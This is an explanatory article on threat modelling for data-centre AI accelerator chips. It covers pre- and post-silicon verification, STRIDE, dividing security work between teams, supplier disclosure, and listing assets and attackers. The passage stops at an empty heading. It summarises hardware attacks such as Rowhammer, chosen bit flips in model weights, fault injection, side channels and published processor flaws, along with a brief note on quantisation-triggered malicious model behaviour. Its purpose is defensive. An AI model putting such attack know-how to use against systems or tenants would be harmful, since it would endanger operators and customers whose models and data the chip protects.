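# Threat modelling for AI chips, before and after fabrication, by security, hardware and AI teams

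## How an AI chip is made and what a threat model of it contains

An AI accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built to run or train neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are familiar examples. A threat model of such a chip is a written account of what its makers and users need to protect, who might attack it and how, which defences apply, and what assumptions the analysis makes.

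Threat modelling came to hardware from software, where a vendor can usually ship a fix after release. Nobody can rewrite the circuits of a manufactured chip, so its makers do much of their security checking on the design before fabrication. They do the rest on the finished chip, whose internals they can barely observe.

### From specification to data centre

A chip starts as a specification of what it must compute, how fast, on how much power, and how it connects to the rest of a server. Architects turn this into a plan of blocks and into abstract software models of the chip. Programmers can already use those models to write firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip itself. Changes are easy to make at this point, but there is little to inspect. As Mishra, Morad and Ziv explain in *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era* (2017), the early models preserve only the basic behaviour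 of the interfaces between hardware and software.

Engineers then write the logic in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how the values in the chip's registers change with each tick of the clock. They check this code by simulating it, by loading it onto reconfigurable hardware that imitates the chip (emulation), and by formal verification, which proves mathematically that the design always satisfies a stated property. These checks are called pre-silicon verification. Fixing a flaw found at this stage means editing the code and testing it again.

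Design tools convert the RTL into logic gates and then into a physical layout. Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the manufacturer, after which the logic is fixed. The manufacturer is often another company. TSMC, for example, fabricates both Microsoft's and Meta's current accelerators. During fabrication, the design team has no chip to examine, but it can keep developing firmware on emulators.

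The first chips go to a laboratory for post-silicon testing. Even switching one on is hard. According to Mishra and colleagues, engineers commonly leave out complex features, such as power management and security, until the chip starts reliably. That takes a few days to a week, and restoring the features can take several more days. The security functions are therefore among the later things to run on real silicon, and the launch date has already fixed the schedule. If the tests expose a serious fault in the logic, the chip needs a respin, which means correcting the design, verifying it again and paying for another fabrication.

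Good preparation can greatly shorten this phase. Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026), which announces its inference accelerator, describes a pre-silicon environment that modelled the computation and communication patterns of large language models. AI models were running on the chip within days of the first packaged part arriving. The announcement covers performance and schedule, so it is not evidence of how quickly security testing can be done.

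Once the chip is in a data centre, only the parts that its designers made adjustable can change. Meta relied on one such part, the firmware, to fix a fault in its MTIA 2i accelerator. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1% of servers tested with an improved stress test in 2024 lost their connection to the chip. About 0.1% of production servers running certain models had a similar problem under heavy load. The cause was a deadlock in which the chip's control processor was waiting for data from the host server, that data was queued behind other transfers, and those transfers were waiting for the control processor. Meta could not alter the circuits involved, but a firmware update removed the deadlock by moving the data the control processor needed into the chip's own memory.

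The deadlock was an escape, a flaw that passes the checks at one stage and is found only at a later one. Nobody had attacked anything, but a customer who learned to trigger the deadlock at will could have used it to take servers offline.

### Visibility against realism

Every method of checking a chip has a drawback. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *GSIM* that software simulation shows every signal in a design but is the slowest method. They measured a widely used simulator at about 0.9 kHz (900 clock cycles a second) on XiangShan, a large open-source processor. Emulators built from tens of field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can reconfigure) reach about 1 MHz at high cost, according to *Parendi* (2024), a paper on parallel simulation. The MTIA 2i chip runs at 1.35 GHz. The table shows how long one second of a chip's operation takes at each of these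 speeds, with signal counts from Mishra and colleagues.

| | Software simulation | FPGA emulation | Finished chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | about 0.9 kHz | up to about 1 MHz | 1.35 GHz |
| Time to run one second of chip operation | about 17 days | about 22 minutes | one second |
| Internal signals an engineer can read | all | hundreds to a few thousand | about a hundred |
| Power, heat and electrical noise | estimates only | those of the FPGAs, not of the chip | real |
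| Changing the logic | edit and rerun | recompile, in hours to days | respin |

The 17-day figure is probably too low for a data-centre accelerator, which is larger than XiangShan, because simulation slows as designs grow. Chen and colleagues measured 900 kHz on a small student-built processor, a thousand times the speed they got on XiangShan. Mishra and colleagues put silicon at about a billion times faster than RTL simulation, while the XiangShan measurement implies a factor nearer a million. Faster simulators help somewhat. GSIM, which Chen and colleagues built, started Linux on XiangShan 7.34 times faster than the standard tool, which would cut 17 days to a little over two. In practice, teams simulate blocks separately with short tests and run long, realistic workloads on emulators and the chip.

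For security, the loss of realism matters as much as the loss of speed. RTL contains no voltages or temperatures, so it may partly or wholly omit side channels, which are unintended signals, such as timing or power use, that reveal secret data. It may also omit many effects of fault injection, which is the deliberate causing of errors in a chip, for instance by disturbing its power supply. Engineers can measure these effects on silicon, but when they see a secret leaking, they can read only a hundred or so signals to find the cause, and only those that designers chose and wired up before tape-out. Mishra and colleagues estimate that such validation aids take up more than 20% of a modern chip's area. An attacker who can reach them can read the same signals, so they belong in the threat model too.

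Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) write in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* that verification, which includes checking a chip's logic before tape-out, may take 80% of design effort. They also write that first-silicon success, where the first version manufactured is good enough to go into production, is at its lowest since 2004. Both figures come from a 2024 industry survey by Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools, and Wilson Research Group. The report summarises a meeting of chip-design and machine-learning researchers that the US National Science Foundation sponsored.

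The 80% looks like an upper bound. The next edition of the same survey, Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), reports that verification takes roughly half of project time, though time is a different measure from effort. The figure for first-silicon success is firmer, and it has fallen from 14% of projects in Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) to 5% of respondents in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

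Those two numbers are roughly comparable. They are harder to compare with the older ones that Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, 32% for 2020 and 24% for 2022, because the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against exact comparison across that change. Also, 5% of the 320 participants working on custom chips is only about 16 people. The downward trend is still hard to dismiss. Most projects now manufacture more than one version before production, so security teams can often get a weakness found on first silicon fixed in a respin, provided someone reports it before the corrected design is closed.

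More checking of the same kind might not restore the old success rate. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though each block is correct, the formal properties pass and the software starts in emulation. The failures come from interactions between parts that different teams validated separately. The MTIA deadlock, in which three participants each waited on another, fits this description well.

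### The example chip, and how accelerators differ from ordinary processors

An invented chip will serve as the example from here on. It is an inference accelerator for a data centre, which means that it runs trained models and does not train them. It has these parts:

- Compute cores, which do the arithmetic of neural networks and hold small amounts of working data.
- External memory, in separate chips beside the accelerator, which holds the models.
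- A host link, which connects the accelerator to the server's ordinary processor and carries requests in and answers out.
- Firmware on a small control processor, which starts the chip, schedules work and sets the control registers that decide which job may use which region of memory.

Two customers, A and B, rent the chip at the same time. Each has loaded its own model, and neither should be able to read or disturb the other's.

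The parts of these chips are ordinary. MTIA 2i has 64 processing elements, up to 128 GB of external memory, a standard PCIe link to its host and a four-core control processor. Maia 200 has 216 GB of external memory and serves several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

An AI chip offers attackers different targets from an ordinary processor. A trained model's weights (the numbers produced by training) can be worth more than the hardware, and they stay in external memory while the model is in service. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey on using language models to check hardware, adds two more targets, activations (the intermediate values a network computes from a user's input) and privileged control paths.

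Accelerators also operate with errors that would be unacceptable elsewhere. Meta's MTIA 2i uses a type of memory without built-in error-correcting code (ECC), which adds extra bits to detect and repair flipped bits. Meta considered running the memory unprotected because a model's answers are statistical anyway. Coburn and colleagues then found memory errors on 24% of an initial 1,700 servers. When they injected errors deliberately, the damage depended on which bits flipped. Flips in lookup-table indices, or in particular bits of a weight, could corrupt the output or turn it into a value that is not a number. Meta switched on error correction in the memory controller, which reduced throughput by 10 to 15%.

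An AI model's tolerance of errors helps against random faults but can also hide an attack. A random bit flip may do nothing, but an attacker who can choose the flip will choose a harmful one, and a model that still gives plausible answers raises no alarm. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, by Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, reports experiments on attacks of this sort, in which a model keeps working but misclassifies chosen inputs. The paper calls the work preliminary because it studied the models themselves and not their behaviour on particular accelerators.

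Cloud providers have shared ordinary processors between customers for much longer than accelerators, and accelerator security is catching up unevenly. Islam and colleagues point to Nvidia's H100, which can run work in a hardware-isolated environment and give a customer cryptographic proof that the environment is intact. They also find that security research has concentrated on GPUs and paid little attention to TPUs and the newer chips for language models.

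Finally, the chip's behaviour depends on the model it runs, which may not exist when engineers verify the design. Meta's deadlock affected only servers running certain models. Some models now in production on MTIA 2i were developed after Meta froze the chip's design, so no pre-silicon test could have included them.

### The parts of a threat model

An asset is anything whose secrecy, correctness or availability must be protected. On the example chip, the assets include both customers' weights, the key that authenticates firmware and the registers that divide up the memory. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts with different levels of trust. The host link is one, and another lies between A's and B's regions of the external memory, which are not physically separated.

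The next part of the threat model is a list of attackers and what each can do. Customer B can load any neural network and measure how long its own requests take, but has no physical access to the server. A technician in the data centre has that access but may have no account on the server. Someone at a design contractor or in the factory could add a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in the chip.

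Assumptions are what the team takes for granted, and each attack and defence depends on some of them. In a complete entry, for example, the asset might be A's weights and the attacker B. The attack is that B's job instructs the chip to copy data from an address in A's region. The defence is a circuit that compares every address with the limits in the control registers. The entry assumes that only the firmware can write to those registers and that it writes the right values. If either assumption is false, B can get the weights even if the circuit works as designed.

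To avoid listing only the attacks that come to mind, many teams work through STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types that originated at Microsoft for software. On the example chip:

- Spoofing is passing as someone or something else. B's job labels its memory requests with A's identifier.
- Tampering is unauthorised change. B flips bits in A's weights by Rowhammer, which means accessing neighbouring rows of memory over and over.
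- Repudiation is denying an action when no record can settle the matter. An administrator loads altered firmware, and the chip keeps no log of it.
- Information disclosure is the exposure of secrets. B reads activations that A's last job left in a core's working memory.
- Denial of service is making the chip unavailable. B loads a model that drives the chip into a deadlock.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining rights one should not have. B sends a malformed command that makes the firmware run B's code.

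STRIDE sorts threats by their effect, so one technique can appear in several categories. Fault injection might corrupt a weight, which is tampering, or make the control processor skip a permission check, which is elevation of privilege. STRIDE doesn't cover how likely or costly an attack is, so the team has to add that.

Chipmakers write the threat model early. Intel's *Security Development Lifecycle* has six phases, from planning to support after release, and places the threat model in the second, architecture. The security requirements for the later phases follow from the threat model. This is the right time to influence a design, because the team can still move a trust boundary by redrawing a diagram. But the team has no RTL or chip to examine yet, so whatever it writes about leakage, faults or memory reliability is a prediction.

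## Dividing the work between security engineers, hardware designers and model developers

Making good predictions about a chip that doesn't exist yet takes knowledge that is usually split between departments. Security engineers know how attackers work. Hardware designers know what the circuits will do and what it costs to change them. Model developers know what customers will run.

Maurizio Paganini of Meta told a panel at a 2025 chip-design conference that hardware security is "not something that only one team can contribute to". *Building Secure Chips*, an account of the panel by the vendor Arteris, also quotes Rachana Maitra of the chip company Marvell, who said ordinary validation falls short because it checks that a chip does what the specification requires, while security staff look for behaviour that should never occur and that no specification lists.

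### What each team knows

Security engineers bring knowledge of attackers and past failures, without which a team can miss a whole class of attack. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) studies competitions in which teams secure small devices and attack each other's. One competitor reported that the computer scientists on the team had never heard of fault injection. Another did not know whether any defence against it existed, so their team built none. Although competitors are not a chip company's staff, many model developers have a similar education.

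Specialists also disagree about categories. When Serge Leef joined DARPA, the US defence research agency, he and two colleagues running hardware security programmes each defined the attack surface differently. He recalls in Semiconductor Engineering's *Defining Chip Threat Models To Identify Security Risks* that they settled on four categories: side channels, the supply chain, reverse engineering and malicious hardware. Leef conceded that the list was not exact, but it was good enough for the three of them to work together. An attack that flips bits in a model's weights does not clearly fit any of the four, which is one reason to include model developers when a team draws up such a list for an AI chip.

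Hardware designers know what each block is supposed to guarantee, and they know the paths to an asset that are missing from the architecture diagram, such as debug connections. Kumar and Maitra, in *Security Verification in Practice*, describe a test they staged at Marvell to see how much this knowledge matters. They used information flow tracking, a simulation technique that labels sensitive data and follows it through the design. A control block guarded a subsystem that held the assets. The tool flagged a possible breach because signals leaving the control block could read and write those assets. But the block had already checked those signals and let only authorised ones through. The engineers should have started tracking at the signals entering the block.

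Someone who did not know the design would have reported a flaw that wasn't there. The opposite mistake is worse, because an engineer who wrongly believes that a control block checks everything will dismiss a real breach as a false alarm.

Model developers know which weights and layers matter most, how much error a model tolerates and how a company will serve it, including how many customers share a chip and what stays in memory between requests. Meta needed this knowledge to decide whether to protect the memory of its MTIA 2i chip, because it could not tell from the number of memory errors which ones would ruin a model's output. A model developer and a security engineer can agree on a tolerable error rate but mean different things by it, because the developer is probably thinking of random errors and the engineer of errors that an attacker chooses.

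A model is also a program. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, written for security staff and AI developers, explains that a model's code determines every computation the model performs. An attacker can add layers that use up time and produce nothing useful. Some frameworks (the software libraries in which developers build models) also allow operations that read files or send data over a network. Customer B's model on the example chip is therefore untrusted code, and a security engineer who treats it as a file of numbers will put the trust boundary in the wrong place.

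### Who does the work, who advises and who signs

An Intel author's article in Security Magazine divides some of the work by stage. Security architects and developers write the threat model together, hardware validation experts lead the test planning, and the product team recommends whether to ship. The table below is a proposed extension of this division to the example chip, with the model developers added.

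"Consulted" means that the work isn't finished until the people consulted have replied. The person who signs is accountable for the result and should not be the person who did the work.

| Decision | Does the work | Must be consulted | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset list | Security architect | Designers of each block, firmware engineers, model developers, incident response staff | Chief architect of the chip |
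| Assumptions | Security architect, who names an owner for each one | The owners, the data-centre operator, model developers | Chief architect, once every owner has confirmed |
| Properties to prove | Verification engineers | Designer of the block | Security architect |
| Tests on the chip | Post-silicon test engineers and an internal attack team | Designers for debug access, model developers for realistic workloads | Head of product security |
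| Acceptance of remaining risk | Security architect, who lists what is still open | All three teams and the data-centre operator | Executive responsible for the product |
| Response after release | Incident response team | Firmware engineers, designers, model developers, the data-centre operator | Head of product security |

The asset list comes first because nobody will test whether an asset is protected if it isn't on the list. Mike Borza of Synopsys, which sells chip-design tools, argued on the *Semiconductor Engineering* panel that a threat model should also state what is out of scope. If the chip's makers decide not to hide how long A's requests take, they should write that down so that A's model developers can object while the design can still change.

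Each assumption needs its own owner because one entry can depend on the work of several people. In the entry on A's weights, a hardware designer can vouch that only the firmware can write to the control registers, but only a firmware engineer can vouch that the firmware writes the right values.

Turning a threat model entry into a formal property is difficult. Intel (2026) warns in its annual platform security report that writing accurate and complete properties takes deep knowledge of the design, and that poor ones produce false alarms or miss bugs. A proof can therefore succeed and still leave the asset exposed if the property doesn't match the threat model. The security architect's signature is a check against such mismatches.

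Model developers need to take part in tests on the chip because some flaws appear only under certain workloads. A test engineer running a standard benchmark might never have triggered Meta's deadlock.

The product team can recommend shipping, but an executive should accept the remaining risk, since the alternative may be a respin and only an executive can approve the cost of one. The executive must consult the model developers before deciding, because they or their customers bear the loss if the weights leak.

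Incident response staff appear in both the first and last rows because they know which weaknesses attackers actually use. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations. Two of them thought it was particularly useful to bring incident responders into threat-modelling sessions, but this rarely happened, mostly because the responders had no time.

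The same interviews suggest a drawback to requiring so many signatures. Most participants wanted development teams to adopt threat modelling because they found it useful. They feared that compulsion would turn it into box-ticking, and one expected teams under compliance rules to stop writing things down. However, these organisations mostly work with software and IT systems, which they can change later, whereas a chip team can't change the logic after tape-out. A reasonable compromise is to require signatures for the six decisions and let each team choose how it searches for threats.

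### How Intel organises the work

Intel has published more than most companies about how it organises this work, though largely on pages that also promote its products. According to Intel's *Threat Modeling*, security architects start a threat model during product planning and maintain it through deployment. Intel archives the models and regularly reviews them against known and emerging attacks.

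Once a threat model is written, its authors present it to a forum of security experts, who check whether it is complete and consistent with the architecture, and whether the architecture would stop the threats listed. According to Intel's *Security Architecture Review*, the reviewers come from across disciplines and give the development team an action plan. Intel's history of its security work dates the forum to between 2010 and 2017.

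Intel's *Secure Development Practices* describes a review that covers microcode (the lowest-level instructions inside a processor), hardware, firmware, software and cryptography. A company making AI accelerators would also need to include the models. Otherwise the reviewers could approve a memory design without any of them knowing which errors a model can tolerate.

Intel also has a research group, INT31, that tries to break its products and works at every stage of product engineering. According to Intel's account of its security research, the group's tasks include assessing architectures, updating threat models to cover new attacks and building working exploits. The products it studies include AI accelerators. The group also helps to assess flaws that outsiders report and to check whether a fix removes the root cause, so people who helped with a threat model can later find out what it missed.

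At Intel's security hackathons, the architects and developers who built a product join attackers in looking for its flaws. Intel's *Secure Product Development* reports that the company held 118 of these hackathons in 2022. Intel uses the number and type of flaws found to judge how well the product team did its security work, which gives managers a measure that the team did not produce itself.

Anders Fogh, who leads Intel's offensive security research, writes in Intel's *Proactive Security Assurance* that placing researchers inside development shortened the time between finding a flaw and telling the developers, and that product teams now find more flaws themselves. His account is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the placement works. In explaining why Intel disclosed more hardware flaws in 2024 (21, all found internally), he also credits formal methods and fresh checks of older products.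 Nobody outside Intel can separate the effect of moving the researchers from the effect of the new tools.

Researchers who sit with a product team learn the design faster, but they may become reluctant to fail it. A separate review forum helps, although the separation is incomplete at Intel because its researchers also contribute to architecture reviews.

### When different companies own the chip, the cloud and the model

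Meta designs the MTIA chip, runs it in its own data centres and develops models for it. When servers began to lose contact with their chips, Meta had the failing machines, the models that triggered the fault and the firmware that could fix it. Although it still needed an outside manufacturer, it could examine all of these without another firm's permission.

Microsoft designs the Maia 200 chip and operates the cloud, but at least one of the models the chip serves comes from OpenAI. In other cases, the chip vendor, the cloud operator and the AI developer are three separate firms. If a fault like Meta's occurred in such a case, the operator would see the symptoms, the developer would have the models and the vendor would have the design files. Each firm would have commercial reasons to keep its information secret.

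Companies guard their product designs and threat models closely. Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) studied threat modelling for medical devices in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*. The security experts in the study would not share product designs or discuss the threat models of their own products, so the researchers invented realistic devices for them to analyse.

An AI developer could give the chip vendor a stand-in model with the real model's layers and sizes but random weights. That should be enough to test for deadlocks and some timing leaks, provided that the pattern of memory accesses doesn't depend on the weights. The vendor would learn little about error tolerance, because the damage from a flipped bit depends on the trained weights. The developer has to run those tests itself and send the vendor the results.

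Contracts can settle who must report a flaw and how quickly, who may test the hardware and who pays for a fix, but they can't make a supplier competent. Verreydt and colleagues' participants found that outside suppliers varied in how much security documentation they could provide, and one said that getting an outside host to fix a problem took tickets, long email exchanges and phone calls. The best time to ask suppliers about documentation and fixes is before signing. Participants also described a case in which threat modelling during procurement later prevented a particular ransomware attack.

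A contract should also leave customers free to probe the hardware for flaws. In March 2025 researchers at Google, which runs a large cloud, disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD processors check that a microcode update is genuine. Intel, a rival of AMD, says in its 2026 report that the flaw affects every generation of AMD's Zen design from the first to the fifth. If cloud operators had to promise not to attack the chips they buy, vendors would lose some of their most capable testers.

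**Disclosure under secrecy** lets one firm inspect another's design without making it public. Intel reports that it works with leading cloud providers to assess the security of its confidential computing technology, which isolates a customer's work from the rest of the machine. Such joint assessments can bring in expertise that the vendor lacks, but they are less useful to an AI developer who rents the machine and sees only the conclusion. Intel also publishes the source code of one component, the software module that manages its isolated virtual machines. An AI developer can inspect that code without anyone's permission, but not the circuits it runs on.

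**Attestation** gives a customer cryptographic evidence of which firmware and software a machine is running. On the example chip, A could refuse to load its weights until it had checked that the firmware was an approved version. A would then not have to take the operator's word that no technician had swapped the firmware.

The check doesn't show whether the approved version is any good, or reveal unknown flaws in the circuits. StackWarp, another AMD processor flaw that Intel's report describes, let a malicious host machine take control of a program inside a protected virtual machine. Before researchers discovered it, a customer could have verified an affected machine's attestation and found nothing wrong.

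Design teams also often license finished blocks, such as memory controllers, from other firms and build them into their own chips. Li, in *Threat Modeling for SoC Security Design*, explains how IEEE P3164, an industry standard for describing the security of such blocks, splits the work. The supplier delivers the design with a machine-readable file that lists the block's assets, the ports and settings through which someone could observe or influence each asset, and the resulting weaknesses. The company building the chip uses this file to make the threat model for the whole chip, and it can add weaknesses and threats that arise from its own use of the block.

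This split is sensible because the supplier knows the block and the integrator knows what surrounds it. The supplier must also say whether each weakness involves a side channel. But the field for advice to the integrator, such as mitigations and configuration settings, is optional, so a supplier could follow the format and still leave out a setting the block needs to stay safe. Integrators should make that field compulsory in the contract.

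### How sharing breaks down

Interfaces can easily be left without an owner because the team on each side can regard its own half as finished. Intel's TDX Connect, which encrypts traffic between a server's processor and a device such as a GPU, requires a suitable Intel processor, an updated Intel software module, an operating system that supports the feature and a device that meets the matching standard. The security of one link may therefore depend on three companies. On the example chip, the simplest remedy is to name one person responsible for both sides of each trust boundary.

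Teams also assume that someone else has dealt with a threat. One of Verreydt and colleagues' participants thought this a bigger problem than inconsistent diagrams. Suppose A's last job leaves activations in a core's working memory. The designers may expect the firmware to clear the memory between jobs. The firmware engineers may expect the scheduling software to keep A and B on different cores, and its developers may not know that leftover data is a risk. If nobody clears the memory or separates the jobs, B can read A's data. Writing down each assumption and giving it an owner would expose the gap, because the owner would have to confirm that the memory is cleared.

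Consulting a team late causes a different problem, because fewer fixes are still possible. Several of the Dutch security teams were busy with a backlog of applications already in use, and one participant asked of problems found at that stage, "what can you still do, right?" Usually less can be done for a chip than for software. Model developers who first see the design after tape-out can ask for a firmware change or avoid a feature, but they can't add error correction to a memory that has none or create a separate protected region for the most sensitive weights. Meta could switch on error correction for MTIA 2i only because the memory controller already supported it.

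Even a threat that the team identifies in time may not be addressed. Follow-up in the Dutch organisations was mostly ad hoc and usually fell to the development team, whose product owner might have other priorities. This means the people who would have to make the repair also decide whether it is needed. The table separates who does the work from who signs it off, which is meant to prevent this.

Small companies will struggle to keep the roles apart. Leef divided chip designers into four groups by their security resources. Large semiconductor companies had plenty of in-house expertise, while firms that make chips for their own systems had some, and their managers questioned the expense. Start-ups making connected devices cared mainly about getting to market. A start-up with one security engineer can't have a review board, but it can pay an outside laboratory to attack the chip and ask an engineer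 who works on another block of the chip to review each threat-model entry.

### How much evidence there is for joint teams

The case for bringing security engineers, hardware designers and model developers together for threat modelling rests on very little evidence, mostly companies' descriptions of their own practice, expert opinion and studies of people who do not design chips.

In the research closest to hardware, Tomlinson and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 executives, technical managers, product evaluators and users of IT hardware about what drives or prevents the adoption of secure hardware. The interviews bear on whether organisations will pay for security, not on how engineers should divide the work. Verreydt and colleagues' participants worked in energy, finance, shipping, transport and the public sector. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 developers of open-source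 software. None of these studies compares a joint team with separate ones.

Thompson and colleagues' 12 interviews with medical-device experts offer some indirect support for involving people with varied backgrounds. The experts did not work through threats in a fixed order, and their personal experience strongly shaped what they considered, especially when they proposed defences. If people tend to think of what they have met before, a more varied group should think of more. But the researchers state that a qualitative study like theirs cannot test which practices are effective.

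They also review earlier experiments that are a little more relevant. In one, 14 student teams designed and built a secure hub for connected devices, and those with more thorough designs and threat models wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. In another, people who followed the same threat-modelling method produced very different results. Thoroughness seems to help and the choice of people seems to matter, but neither experiment tested whether the people should come from different departments.

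Any such test would be hard to interpret. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study of teams using different threat-analysis techniques, warns that a team's results may depend on how well its members work together and what they already know. A newly formed joint team could do badly just because its members had never met.

A chip company could compare joint teams with separate reviewers at modest cost. Kumar and Maitra put artificial bugs into Marvell's designs to see whether their tools would catch them. A company could similarly give a design with hidden flaws to several joint teams and several sets of separate reviewers, then compare what they found and how many false alarms they raised. Some of the flaws should look harmless to a hardware designer but not to a model developer.

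## Listing assets, attackers and assumptions

A joint team should begin its first session by agreeing which system it is modelling, because the term "AI system" is too broad. In Help Net Security's *AI isn't one system, and your threat model shouldn't be either*, Naor Penso, security chief of the AI chipmaker Cerebras, advises dividing AI systems by what they do, how people use them, how sensitive their data is and how much damage a failure or breach would cause. An internal productivity tool and a model that is a company's main product would then have separate threat models, even if both ran on the same chip.

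This advice suits a company that operates AI systems better than one that makes chips, since a chipmaker can't know what every customer will run. The chipmaker's team can still follow it by picking the most demanding use they intend to support. For the example chip, this is customer A serving a commercially valuable model while customer B, a stranger to A, runs another model.

In April and May 2024 the security consultancy NCC Group studied AI hardware in personal and edge devices (those that compute near the user) for Google. *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* compares the threats when the model runs on the device or in the cloud, and when one company or several supply the parts. It considers the risks to AI companies, developers, users and device makers separately. These distinctions change the list of attackers. A phone's owner has physical access to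 its chip, so a company that stores a secret model on phones must include its own customers in that list. In a data centre, the operator's staff have that access.

### Drawing the data flow

Next the team draws where data goes. For A's weights on the example chip, the path is:

1. A's engineers convert the trained model into a form the chip can run, often with less precise numbers (quantisation).
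2. A's software on the host server obtains a key, decrypts the weights and sends them over the host link.
3. The firmware assigns A a region of external memory, where the chip stores the weights.
4. The compute cores fetch the weights, apply them to a user's input and keep activations in their working memory.
5. The answer goes back over the host link to A's software and on to the user.

Converting the model happens away from the chip but belongs in the diagram. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites research in which quantisation triggers malicious behaviour in a model. Testing only the original model could miss this.

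Firmware needs its own diagram, tracing its path from the engineers who write it, through the key that signs it, to the control processor. Start-up, debugging and repair also need separate diagrams, because some protections may be off at those times.

The team then marks a trust boundary wherever an arrow joins parts with different levels of trust. The example chip has boundaries at the host link, between A's and B's memory, between customers' jobs and the firmware, and around every licensed block.

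It also helps to note who can redirect each arrow. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD servers that changed the route between the processor's security controller and memory. The controller's reads and writes went to a device the attacker controlled, so its start-up checks passed while important memory protections remained unset. A diagram showing a fixed line from controller to memory would have hidden this possibility.

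### Listing the assets

Some assets, such as A's weights, are valuable in themselves, while others are valuable for what they give access to. On the Semiconductor Engineering panel, Maarten Bron of the testing firm Riscure gave a debug interface as an example of the second kind.

For the AI part of the list, *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel, 2025) proposes eight types of asset. The table applies them to the example chip.

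| Type of AI asset | On the example chip |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Users' requests |
| Outputs | The model's answers |
| Output details or explanations | Confidence scores, if A's software asks for them |
| Dataset | Absent, though the weights may have memorised parts of the training data |
| Model parameters | Weights in external memory, activations in the cores |
| Validation or monitoring criteria | Thresholds that raise an alarm, such as a maximum error count |
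| Validation or monitoring results | Error counts and performance logs |
| Hyperparameters | The number, type and size of the model's layers |

The monitoring rows are easy to forget. An attacker who can read the error counts may learn which attempts to corrupt memory are working, and one who can raise the alarm threshold can hide those attempts.

The eight types leave out the firmware key, the control registers and the chip's computing time. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues meant their method to extend an existing threat model, so a chip team also needs a conventional list of hardware assets.

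Part of that hardware list has a standard format. The standards body Accellera published SA-EDI (Security Annotation for Electronic Design Integration) in 2021. IEEE P3164 builds on it, and under it suppliers list the assets of the blocks they license out. With such a list, an integrator can avoid having to work out again what is inside every block.

The engineer still has to decide what counts as an asset and how much it matters. A memory controller's supplier can list the registers that hold address limits, but it doesn't know that the data passing through will be a model worth stealing. The separation between A and B depends on the controller, the firmware and the cores, so it isn't an asset of any single block. Pavani Jella, who represented P3164 on the panel, argued that chip security needs block suppliers, tool vendors and design-service firms to work together.

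### Starting from assets or from known attacks

A team that has listed its assets can look for threats in two ways. It can take a known attack from a source such as MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems) and ask whether each step would work on its design. Or it can take each weakness in the design and ask what an attacker who exploited it could do to each asset.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues prefer to start from the assets. They define nine abilities an attacker might gain:

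- Four concern reading: all of an asset, part of it, indirectly through its effects, or only whether and how often something uses it.
- Four concern writing: any change, limited changes, indirect influence, or adding data without being able to read the rest.
- The last is withholding the asset from others.

Suppose the team finds that B can measure how long A's jobs take, and records that B can indirectly read A's hyperparameters. A known attack that works out a model's architecture from timing needs this ability, so it applies. When someone publishes another attack a year later, the team compares what the attack requires with what it has already recorded. If the team had started from attacks, it would have to go through the design again for each one. Marc Witteman of Riscure told the panel that about 1,000 publications on threats appear every year.

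The method fits some hardware attacks less well. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues demonstrate it on a system that retrieves documents for a language model. They class fault injection as a way to gain indirect influence. That describes a random bit flip, but an attacker who can choose which bit of a weight to flip has far more control. Their rules also assume that anyone who can make limited changes to an asset can read part of it, but a Rowhammer attacker may be unable to read the memory they alter. The rules are deliberately cautious so that defenders exclude the abilities an attacker lacks instead of having to think of each one they have.

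Starting from assets can also miss weaknesses that nobody on the team has noticed. Known attacks often expose these, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues regard catalogues like ATLAS as complementary to their method. A sensible order is to analyse the assets first and then check the result against recent attacks on similar chips.

### Describing attackers by their access

A team can check whether B is able to reach a register, but it can't check how badly B wants to. It should therefore describe attackers by their access:

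- **A remote user** sends requests to A's model and sees the answers and how long they take.
- **A co-tenant**, such as B, also chooses what the chip computes and which memory addresses it uses.
- **A host administrator** controls the server's software, including the hypervisor, which runs customers' virtual machines.
- **A person with physical access** can open the server, attach equipment or swap parts.
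- **A supplier** can alter a part before the chipmaker or operator receives it.
- **An insider** at the chipmaker has legitimate access to design files, signing keys or debug passwords.

Host administrators can do a lot without touching the machine. *Mior* needed only software, and so does *SKYFALL*, an attack that lets privileged software recover data from protected virtual machines through traces left in an AMD processor's cache.

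The boundary with a supplier can run inside a single package, because some packages combine smaller chips, called chiplets, from different makers. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) describes a defence that puts security checks in the silicon base connecting the chiplets. A trusted factory could make the base with older, cheaper technology. Because the base would contain the network interfaces, an untrusted chiplet could not forge the identifiers on its messages. The team would still have to trust whoever designed and made the base.

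One person can belong to several of these groups, so combinations are worth listing separately. A technician who also has an administrator's password can do more than a technician and an administrator acting independently.

Attackers' motives affect which harms the team should consider. Smith and Ingram observe that attackers have traditionally sought higher privileges, access to more of a network, or data. Against an AI system, they may also want to slow it down, flood it with false positives or make it less accurate. For each attacker, the team should therefore consider how they could degrade the system as well as what they could steal.

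### Writing assumptions that a test can disprove

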